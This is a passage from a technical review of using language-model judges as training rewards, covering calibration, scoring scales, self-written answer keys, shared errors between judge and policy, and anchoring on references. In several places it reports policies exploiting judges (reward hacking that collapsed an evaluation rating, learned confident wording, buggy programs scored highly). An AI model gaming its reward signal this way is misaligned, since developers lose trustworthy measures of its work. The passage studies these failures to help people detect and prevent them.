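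Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this correction in reinforcement learning. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model from their company, FuturixAI, with an added output layer trained to choose among named options. Given a mathematics problem and one answer, but no reference response or answer key, it estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, without generating any text. The program runs the judge twice, once with each order of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then averages the two probabilities and applies Platt scaling. The researchers fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept both values fixed during training.

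For comparison, they read the probability from the next token of the judge's base model, using the same prompt, order averaging and calibration data. The base model was more overconfident than the FuturixAI judge. Platt scaling reduced a raw probability of 0.90 to 0.69 for the base model and to 0.85 for the FuturixAI judge.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 5,584 problems with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the score gaps matters. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, along with each judge's calibration on the policy's own answers during training:

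| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – | – |
| Next-token probability | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 |
| FuturixAI judge | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – | – |

The FuturixAI judge trained the policy about as well as the answer key did. The random reward added little, so the gain didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. But the FuturixAI judge's 1.3-point lead over the next-token judge has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one training run. Halving the calibration error therefore didn't clearly produce a better policy. One reason is that in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so even an accurate judge had almost nothing to separate in those groups.

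The results were weaker on 1,758 hard problems, which the untrained policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. After 50 steps on these problems, the policy trained with the judge reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for the policy trained with the answer key. This gap could be due to chance, but the judge-trained policy's accuracy on the training problems was also lower near the end of training, at 19.6% against 23.0%. The judge had become overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct.

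The researchers blame this overconfidence for the shortfall, since wrong answers received an average reward of 0.41 and correct ones only 0.73. But in this experiment they also gave partial credit for the steps before an answer's first error. Wrong answers had an average progress score of 0.51, and half of that counted towards the reward, so partial credit can explain about half of the 0.41. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of partial credit from that of poor calibration.

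The direction of the judge's errors suggests that a fixed correction partly reflects how common correct answers were in the calibration data. Only 36% of the answers used to fit a and b were correct. On the full training set, where the policy did much better, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. On the hard problems, where the policy did worse, the judge's probabilities were too high. Reference-based scores could drift in the same way, because a policy that improves against a fixed reference wins more often than it did when developers fitted the correction. A moving reference should reduce this drift by keeping the win rate near 50%.

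A correction may also fail to transfer to other subjects. Fitting one on mathematics lowered the FuturixAI judge's calibration error on four other kinds of task, but raised the next-token judge's error on all four. On code, the FuturixAI judge's error was still 0.142, and recalibrating on 100 labelled code answers lowered it to 0.090. The judge can't run the code, so it can miss a bug that only shows up in unusual cases. Recalibration brings its confidence closer to its actual accuracy but doesn't help it find such bugs.

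Platt scaling also keeps the ranking of responses the same as long as a is positive, so it can't correct a wrong ranking or separate two responses that the judge has scored equally. Averaging over the two presentation orders can change the ranking. When the researchers left it out, the next-token judge lost 5.4 points of accuracy on one benchmark and 8.8 on another, while the FuturixAI judge lost at most 0.8. But the average doesn't distinguish a tie from a preference for whichever response comes first, because scores of 0.50 and 0.50 have the same average as scores of 1 and 0.

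### Graded verdicts and numeric scales

Asking the judge for a grade avoids the need for token probabilities, but the choice of scale can affect the result. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen numeric scales, changing only the scale in the prompt. After all scores were converted to a range from 0 to 100, 14.2% of those from the other scales differed from the score on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20.

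Even on the familiar 0-to-1 scale, 28.1% of scores moved by more than 10 points on a test of instruction-following, compared with 4.8% on Arena-Hard. The scale generally mattered more for tasks that require judgment than for those with a checkable answer.

The largest changes came from the judge's preference for round numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it scored 58.5% of the answers at 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. On the scale from 0 to 5, it scored 78.9% at the maximum, which converts to 100, so the scores were also saturated. If eight answers to a prompt each had an independent 78.9% chance of the maximum score, all eight would tie at the maximum in 15% of groups. The real share would probably be higher, because the answers to an easy prompt tend to all be good.

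Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer helped more on MATH-500 than on Arena-Hard. With the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. A correct mathematical answer clearly deserves the maximum, but for an open-ended answer the judge still has to decide what counts as excellent.

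Kim and colleagues studied scores for single responses and left open whether comparisons have the same problem. A graded comparison can avoid numbers in the prompt by using labels such as "slightly better". The judge may still overuse some labels, so developers should check how often it picks each one.

More levels can also give a policy more ways to exploit the judge. When Reflection AI trained its model to answer factual questions, it first used five levels that distinguished confident answers from hedged ones. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. Reflection AI switched to three levels: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one.

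### The reward for Beam

Reflection AI used a graded comparison to train a separate "alignment teacher" to be helpful in conversation, and later transferred what that model had learned to Beam, a large open-weight model. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed reference on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. Its verdict on a five-level scale became the score.

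Reflection AI used several unnamed models to write possible references for each prompt. It arranged the models in a fixed order of priority and kept the first response whose claims were accurate and up to date. It dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no response passed. The choice of models determined how hard the references were to beat. Scores were saturated from the start when the references were too easy to beat, and became saturated by the end of training when the references came from mid-sized models.

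Reflection AI also tried two other kinds of score. When the judge scored each response on its own, the scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the available range. The judge's preference probabilities saturated, so the policy received nearly the maximum reward for answers that were barely better than the reference or no better at all. This is direct evidence of saturation in comparisons with a reference, although Reflection AI gives no distribution like the one in *RRC*.

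A graded comparison didn't prevent reward hacking. Under the first version of the training recipe, the policy's rating on a separate evaluation rose early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. Reflection AI switched to stronger judges and references for the second version, and the rating stopped improving early but didn't collapse. After further fixes for reward hacking, the rating rose throughout the third run. Since the judges and the references changed together, these runs don't show which change prevented the collapse.

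Reflection AI also subtracted a length penalty from the reward because the judge preferred longer answers. It added two graders that lowered the reward for unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions, and for withholding content, such as refusing without good reason. The weight of each of the graders' complaints depended on how often human labels confirmed it. With these adjustments, the final reward is no longer the probability of beating the reference, even if the judge's score is well calibrated.

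The separate evaluation used another judge, which Reflection AI also adjusted to match human labels. This judge compared models with six reference models, from weak to strong, on 455 prompts. Reflection AI then fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. The ratings predicted that Beam would beat GLM 5.2, a competing open model, 56.5% of the time. Beam won 56.3% of the comparisons by human raters.

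This is a good result for the evaluation as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the training reward because it concerns a different judge and an average over many prompts, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. The close match is also partly luck, since Reflection AI's regular rounds of human labelling used 200 to 300 prompts, which gives a win rate a standard error of about three percentage points.

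### What to watch during training

Calibration can get worse as the policy changes, so developers need to keep checking it. One easy measure is the share of scores below 0.1 and above 0.9. If many scores cluster near 1, the policy's responses are probably now much better than the reference, and if many cluster near 0, the reference is probably too strong. Many scores at both ends suggest that the judge is overconfident. To check this, developers can have the judge compare pairs of responses that people consider about equally good. If the judge is well calibrated, most of these scores should be close to 0.50.

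The spread of scores within each group shows how much signal is left for GRPO. Reflection AI derived a formula in which the average reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards within groups. It estimated the constant from one training run and used the formula to predict the gains in 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts.

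Developers can use the spread of scores to choose prompts before training starts. Reflection AI scored 16 responses to each of its factual questions and discarded any question whose responses all got the same reward. It then drew equal numbers of questions from five bands of average reward. But an inaccurate judge can also produce a wide spread. For example, a judge that overrates long answers will spread the scores, and the policy will learn to write longer answers.

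Detecting that kind of error requires judgments that the policy isn't trained on. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked every training answer against the answer key, without using the result as a reward, and found that the gap between reward and accuracy stayed nearly constant over 100 steps on the full set of problems. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers look for the same signs of over-optimisation with a held-out judge. Wang and colleagues used an oracle this way in *GRAM*. The two judges may still share a mistake, even if the training reward and the held-out judge's scores both rise.

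Human labels can reveal such shared mistakes, but they go out of date. Reflection AI collected new labels every two weeks on answers from its latest models. In the early rounds, coverage most influenced which answer people preferred. As the models improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. A judge fitted only to the early labels would have kept rewarding longer, more complete answers after people had started to prefer more focused ones.

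## Using the judge's own answer as the answer key

If a question has a definite answer, a judge can check a candidate response against an answer key. If no key exists, the judge can write one by solving the problem without seeing the candidate. It then accepts the candidate only if the two answers agree. The reward is usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of an error this could catch. The question was how many pictures three children drew altogether. A small policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model with no answer of its own to compare against, scored the solution 0.82 and accepted it. A judge that had already worked out 41 could have rejected the solution because the totals didn't match.

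The method adds little compute, because the judge can reuse one solution for every candidate in a GRPO group. However, many prompts tell the judge to solve the problem itself but show it the candidate first, so the candidate can influence the solution. Some schemes have a program check whether the candidate's answer exactly matches the judge's, while others let the judge read both answers and decide, in which case it may disregard its own.

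### Grading with a reference in MT-Bench

The method goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They noticed that GPT-4 sometimes misjudged answers to elementary maths problems it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was judging misled it.

GPT-4 compared two weaker models' answers to ten maths questions under three prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, which gave 20 judgments per prompt. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, with both answers in view, it still accepted a wrong answer in 6, often because it repeated a mistake from one of the answers. When GPT-4 solved the problem separately and then saw its own solution as a reference, the number fell to 3. The drop from 14 to 3 is too large to be chance,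 but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be.

MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of 80 two-part questions, included GPT-4's answers as references for its maths and reasoning questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked all 40 of these references and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference used the right formula but made a sign error and gave the area as 0 instead of 3, so a judge that followed it would have marked every correct answer wrong.

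### What a judge accepts without a key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) examines what happens when a policy trains against a judge that has no answer key. Qwen3-4B was both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and judged them. DPO trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

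Zhou then used a program to compare the final answers on 1,319 separate test problems with the dataset's solutions. Neither the policy nor the judge saw these solutions, and training did not use them. Over the two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20.

The judge already accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training, and it accepted 91% afterwards. The share accepted by other judges also rose, from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Requiring a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge to all accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones.

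Having the judge settle on its own answer first nearly eliminated these errors. The table shows how many of the trained policy's wrong answers Qwen3-4B accepted under each procedure:

| Procedure | Wrong answers accepted | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Score the candidate directly | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Solve the problem with the candidate in view, then score | 71.9% | 128 |
| Write down an answer with the candidate in view, then compare | 1.2% | 128 |
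| Solve the problem without seeing the candidate, then compare | 1.0% | 1,319 |

In both the second and third procedures, the judge is asked to solve the problem with the candidate in view. In the third, it must state its own answer before comparing the two, and it can accept the candidate only if they match. The smaller sample contained about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% means the judge accepted one of them, but the result on the full test set is nearly the same.

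If a judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, the judge can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is about 7%. It accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, which is far higher, so the candidate must have influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

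The experiment was unusually favourable to the method, though. Zhou kept the policy's accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning, so the same model got 20% of answers right as the policy and 93% as the judge. The two could therefore share few mistakes, and Zhou notes that the result depends on their errors being largely independent. When the policy could reason, it got 84% right on a related set of problems, and after self-play the judge's pass rate was only 0.09 above the true accuracy.

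Zhou also trained the policy with the judge's independent answers as the answer key. In three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat. Rewarding matches with the dataset's own solutions raised accuracy by only 0.03, so the training may have been too short to show much benefit from any reward.

A weak judge can also become worse when it writes its own answer key. On programming problems, Zhou had judges select from 16 programs and compared how often they accepted the selected program with how often it passed hidden tests. Writing a solution first reduced the gap between these rates from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

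Wang found a similar rise in acceptance with GRPO. The study covered 12 combinations of policy and judge. Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations for which it was recorded, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 0.04 in any of the 12. Training on the true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 0.054 but gave the smaller one no clear gain, so the judges don't fully explain the smaller policy's lack of progress. None of these judges wrote its own answer key, so the study supports Zhou's account of the problem but doesn't test the solution.

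### Linking judging to answering

Without an answer key, a judge often fails to apply its knowledge when grading. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks. Three weaker models answered 100 questions per task, and the judges marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Averaged over three of the datasets, the share of answers each judge marked as correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. *SLMJury* (2026) found the same tendency in its three best small judges, with wrong answers marked as correct making up 60–65% of their errors.

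Lin and colleagues then measured the correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and judging another model's answer to it correctly. They controlled for whether the other model's answer was right, because judges did much better on correct answers. Without a reference, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. When each judge saw its own earlier answer as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and was above 0.5 in 22 of the 33.

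A higher correlation between solving and judging ability doesn't necessarily mean better judging. A judge that only compares final answers gives the right verdict whenever its own answer is right, and rejects every correct candidate when its own answer is wrong. This alone would make the two abilities correlate.

On MMLU Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the references helped most when the judge knew the answer and the candidate was wrong. The judges' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. When the judge's own answer was wrong, its judgments got worse. Overall, the reference beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning for judges that answered more than half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to differ on other datasets.

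### When the judge's answer is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues studied what happens when judges can't answer the question. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions, 40 from MT-Bench and 160 new ones on business and finance. Three people with finance degrees labelled each response as correct or incorrect, using reference answers that experts had written or corrected.

In the pairwise test, the judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

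| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o answered incorrectly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

Using GPT-4o's own answers as the reference raised overall agreement, but the gain came entirely from questions it could answer. On questions it couldn't answer, agreement was close to chance. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would miss this, especially if the judge could answer most of the test questions.

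A judge that can't solve a problem grades responses to it badly with or without its own answer as a reference. It is less clear that using its own wrong answer is worse than using no reference. The 95% intervals around 0.28 and 0.14 overlap. All five judges in the study did slightly worse with their own wrong answers when comparing two responses, but four of the five did slightly better with them when grading one response at a time.

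A wrong reference does more harm when the judge could have found the right answer. The researchers added errors to human-written references and tested them on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement was 0.46 without a reference, 0.21 with an edited reference, and 0.50 with a reference taken from an unrelated question, so the plausible errors caused the drop.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested how such errors affect a search for high-scoring answers. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight short Python programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two best programs from each round guided the next. Half of a program's score came from tests visible to the search and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate set of hidden tests checked whether each program was correct. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden test.

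Two of the four tasks were too easy to reveal any problem. These are the counts for the other two, out of 96 programs in each run:

| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge with its own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the programs wrongly merged intervals that don't touch, such as (1, 2) and (3, 4). The ordinary judge identified the line that caused this, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. The problem disappeared once the judge compared the programs with its own correct solution.

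On the second task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations and passed two-thirds of the hidden tests. In one run, the final programs also passed exactly two-thirds of those tests, though their average score was 0.99. In the other run, the pass rate recovered to 96%.

Gozel also had each judge solve the tasks three times. Opus solved the interval task only once, so its success on that task may have been partly luck. If its true success rate is one in three, it would write a correct solution in both runs only one time in nine. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the task all three times. It was also hard to fool without a key. Only 4 of 96 programs got a high score from it while failing the hidden tests. Neither model solved the duration task.

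This is a small study of one family of judges, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. But the results fit those of Krumdick and colleagues, and Gozel published the tests and run records so others can check the counts.

### Independent and shared errors

An example shows why the same method can look so good in one study and so bad in another. Suppose the judge answers 80% of questions correctly and the policy 60%. The program accepts a candidate only if its answer matches the judge's.

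If the errors are independent, both answers are wrong on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of questions. Suppose that two wrong answers match 10% of the time. If instead the models tend to fail on the same questions, both might be wrong on 15%, with 60% of those answers matching. The table compares the two cases:

| Judge's answer | Candidate's answer | Verdict | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
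| Right | Right | Correctly accepted | 48% | 55% |
| Right | Wrong | Correctly rejected | 32% | 25% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrongly rejected | 12% | 5% |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | Correctly rejected | 7.2% | 6% |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Wrongly accepted | 0.8% | 9% |

The total error rates are similar, at 12.8% and 14%, but the types of error differ. When the judge and policy share errors, the judge rejects fewer good answers, because it tends to be right on the questions the policy gets right. But it accepts more than ten times as many bad answers.

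The figure of 15% comes from a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for the chance that two models are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 20% and 40% and a correlation of 0.36, the probability that both models are wrong is 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.15. That correlation is the average Gorbett and colleagues found between models of the same family when they used the models' internal activations to classify claims as true or false.

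Between models of different families, the correlation was 0.26. In the example, that correlation would reduce the share of questions that both get wrong from 15% to 13%, and wrong acceptances from 9% to about 8%. The measured benefit was also small. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. A second way of reading the activations reversed the order, with 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs.

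A more accurate judge would help more. If the judge in the example answered 90% of questions correctly and the correlation stayed at 0.36, wrong acceptances would fall to 5.6% and wrong rejections to 0.7%. But the correlation might not stay the same, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong.

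How often wrong answers match depends heavily on the type of question, because a maths problem can be answered wrongly in many more ways than a multiple-choice question. On a multiple-choice test of Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). In Zhou's experiment with maths problems, the judge was wrong on about 7% of problems and accepted about 1.2% of wrong candidates, which suggests that roughly one in six of its errors matched the candidate's.

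### What the errors do to training

In GRPO, wrong acceptances generally do more harm than wrong rejections. Suppose five of eight candidates are right and the judge's key is wrong. If no candidate matches the key, all eight get a reward of 0 and the prompt provides no signal. But if two of the wrong candidates match the key, those two each get an advantage of 1.73, while the five correct candidates each get −0.58. Training then makes the judge's mistake more likely and the right answer less likely.

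Independent errors therefore mostly waste prompts, while shared errors train the policy to give wrong answers. Training may also raise the share of matching errors above the 60% in the example, because any wrong answer that matches the key earns a reward. This is consistent with the run in which Gozel's programs ended with the same hidden-test score as the judge's own solution.

Shared errors also make the average reward misleading. The policy in the example is right 60% of the time, but its average reward is 0.49 with independent errors and 0.64 with shared ones. A candidate with a reward of 1 has a 98% chance of being right if the errors are independent and an 86% chance if they are shared. For a reward of 0, the chances are 23% and 14%, respectively.

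Developers could replace 1 and 0 with these probabilities, which would make the reward calibrated in the frequency sense. The change would have no effect in GRPO, because standardising the rewards removes it. Developers also couldn't use the probabilities to tell which accepted answers are wrong.

### Tasks with many good answers

For a poem, a travel article or a piece of advice, the judge can compare a candidate with its own response but can't use that response as an answer key, because a candidate can differ from it completely and still be better. Zhou's method requires a final answer that a program can match. Gozel's audit of 27 judge prompts in popular evaluation software excluded three prompts for subjective tasks, because it isn't clear what committing to an answer in advance would mean for such tasks.

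Even a good reference can mislead a judge on such tasks, as with the story endings in *RevisEval*. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judge the original article made its error reports more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. With only the reference summary, the judge did no better than it did without either text. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

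For summaries and similar tasks, it is better to check a response against the source than against another response. Kumar and colleagues found that with only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge found 98% of the errors it found with the full text.

On the writing questions from MT-Bench, *Do Before You Judge* tests whether a judge sticks to its opinion. The judge first gives its own verdict on which of two pieces of writing is better, then uses that verdict to check another model's. The correlation between answering and judging reached 0.93 for one judge, but this doesn't show that self-written references also work for creative writing, because the judge never wrote a model text and graded others against it.

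Programming falls in between. Many different programs can be correct, so requiring an exact match with the judge's program would reject most good solutions, but tests can directly check whether a program behaves correctly. Zhou suggests that for open-ended tasks, judges might commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead of an answer, but leaves this for future work. A rubric could be wrong or incomplete in the same way as a solution.

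### When to pay for a checked answer

Before relying on a judge's own answers, developers can test it on a sample of training problems whose answers they know. Gozel's version took 12 calls per judge and cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for Haiku. The sample needs to cover each type of problem separately, since Opus, the more expensive judge, was worse at the interval task.

The test should also include the policy. The judge can wrongly accept an answer only when the policy is wrong, so its accuracy on those questions matters more than its overall accuracy. In the worked example, the judge is right on 80% of all questions, whether its errors are independent of the policy's or shared. On the questions the policy gets wrong, the judge is right 80% of the time if the errors are independent but only 62.5% if they are shared.

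If the judge does well on those questions and its errors rarely match the policy's, its own answers may be good enough. A verified reference is worth getting when the judge often fails, when both models come from the same starting point and make the same mistakes, or when the problems are so hard that nobody knows how often the judge is right. It is also more useful in a long training run, where the policy has more time to learn the judge's errors.

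Polling more models isn't a dependable substitute. On the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Developers can still use disagreement between models to decide which keys to check first, although this won't reveal mistakes the models share.

A person doesn't necessarily have to write the reference. Krumdick and colleagues compared human-written references with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct. Agreement with the human labels was 0.69 with the human-written references and 0.61 with the GPT-4o answers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so checking a model's answer may be nearly as useful as writing one. Each of their new finance questions took about an hour to create, including the reference.

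A verified reference can also make a cheaper judge good enough. When grading one response at a time, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written answers agreed with people more often than GPT-4o did with its own answers (0.63 against 0.52), but GPT-4o did better when choosing between two responses (0.64 against 0.56). Developers pay for a reference once and can reuse it for every candidate and later training run, whereas a larger judge costs more each time it grades.

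## Anchoring on the reference and on scores shown with it

Even a correct reference helps only if the judge uses it properly. A reference should change the score when it provides evidence about the candidate response's quality, for example by showing that its final answer is wrong. Anchoring occurs when anything else shifts the score, such as the reference's length or a number printed beside it.

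In proof marking, a judge can have good reason to lower a score after seeing a reference. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a judge without a reference solution or marking scheme gave weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too many on a seven-point scale, and the reference lowered those scores. Of the 20 largest disagreements, 80% involved well-presented proofs with basic logical errors.

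### A swap test

Developers can test for anchoring by changing one feature of the reference that shouldn't matter and checking whether the candidates' scores move. They also need to repeat the original judgment unchanged, because a judge's scores vary from run to run. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found this variation even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output repeatable. Averaging eight scores per response raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, which couldn't happen if each response's eight scores were identical.

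A judge that ignores the reference would pass this test. Developers should therefore also change something that does matter, such as the final answer in an answer key, and check that the verdict changes.

The effect of anchoring on training depends on how it changes the gaps between scores. Suppose four candidates deserve scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a reference labelled "3" pulls each score halfway towards 3. The scores become 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, and GRPO recovers the original spacing when it standardises them. But if the judge gives whole numbers and rounds halves up, the scores become 3, 3, 4 and 4, so the first two candidates tie and so do the last two. PPO has a further problem if the label varies between prompts, because a candidate that deserves 2 would get 2.5 beside a reference labelled "3" and 3.5 beside one labelled "5".

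### A score attached to the reference

While evaluating a financial assistant, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found that adding one example of a 4-point response to the judge's prompt shifted the scores of unrelated responses. This led them to study anchoring in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had five judges score responses from 1 to 5 on two benchmarks with human ratings, first without a reference and then with one labelled with its score. The benchmarks supplied the 5-point references, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote weaker ones to fit the descriptions of scores 1 to 4.

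Adding a 5-point reference changed 35–49% of the scores. Many of these changes may be legitimate, since the new scores agreed better with human ratings than those from any other condition. Some may also reflect general instability, because listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, which adds no information, changed 22–46% of the scores on the same benchmarks.

The references labelled 1 to 4 give better evidence of anchoring. DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give candidates scores close to the reference's label. But the reference text changed along with the label, so a reference labelled "2" was also a worse answer than one labelled "4". The experiment also had no unlabelled references. Keeping the text fixed and changing only the number would show how much the number affects the scores.

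### An earlier score for the same response

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5 with three versions of the prompt. The first gave no history, the second described the text as a revision, and the third added an attempt number and an earlier score. They drew the earlier score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it carried no information about the text, but the prompt presented it as genuine.

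Across 192,000 attempted evaluations, including an earlier score lowered the average score for all eight models compared with giving no history. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero for seven of them. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B. With a pass mark of 4, Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

The size of the earlier score didn't always matter. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and its score probabilities were nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, the score it gave rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, which is closer to anchoring in the usual sense.

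The judge may have been pulled towards the earlier score, or it may have become more critical of a text that had apparently failed before. The design can't fully separate these effects, because the prompt with the earlier score also added an attempt number, and every earlier score was a failing mark. The experiment also used no reference response, so it applies to scores shown with references only by analogy.

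Showing a model earlier labels had a similar effect in data from a system that checks marketing messages. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 22% of them when shown no history and 11% when shown the wrong label. On another 219 messages, showing it a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%.

A warning to disregard the history removed the average loss of accuracy on those 219 messages. But it didn't help with the summary, where the drop was 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Telling the judge to analyse the summary step by step increased the drop to 0.63. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant history out of the prompt.

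### A scored example meant to steady the scale

Lail and Markham tried to use anchoring to improve a judge's scoring. Their judge, GPT-5.4, scored four responses to each of about 1,750 prompts in RewardBench 2, and counted as correct when it gave the best response the highest score. Before each judgment, they showed the judge a response to a different prompt, with the score it had given that response earlier.

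With one call per response, accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% with a good example and 73.8% with a bad one. Each figure has a margin of about two points, so the gains are small and uncertain. With eight calls, accuracy was 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a bad one. A one-sentence description of what to look for, such as valid mathematical reasoning, raised accuracy more, to 83.6%.

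This benchmark is a poor test of whether the example keeps the judge's scale consistent across prompts. All four responses to a prompt shared the same example, so anything that raised or lowered their scores together couldn't change which one won. The example might have made scores more comparable without affecting accuracy.

Scored examples can bring a judge's average marks close to human ones without improving its ranking. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark 55 sets of short physics essays. With only marking guidance, the models gave an average mark of 53.6 out of 100, while human markers gave 66.3. Adding five sets with their human marks raised the models' average to 64.0 and reduced the standard deviation from 9.8 to 4.3, below the human figure of 6.1. Agreement with the human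 ranking stayed near zero. The human markers barely agreed on the ranking either, so there was little for the models to match, but the closer average is still not evidence that the models can tell good essays from bad ones.

### A reference that contradicts the judge

A judge can also give a reference too little weight. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on four sets of factual questions. They replaced each correct reference with a false one and told the judges to grade against it. In one example, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference was "Bing Russell" instead of "Shere Khan". The judge marked the answer "Bing Russell" as incorrect, although it matched the reference.

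Some false references were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible mistakes. The table shows how far accuracy fell on SciQ, a set of science questions where the drops were generally largest:

| Judge | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 points | 22.0 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 points | 19.1 points |
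| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 points | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |

With random references, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was about 50% because it rejected most candidates, not because it guessed. It correctly rejected 86% of the candidates that disagreed with the reference, but accepted only 14% of those that matched it, because they contradicted the model's own knowledge.

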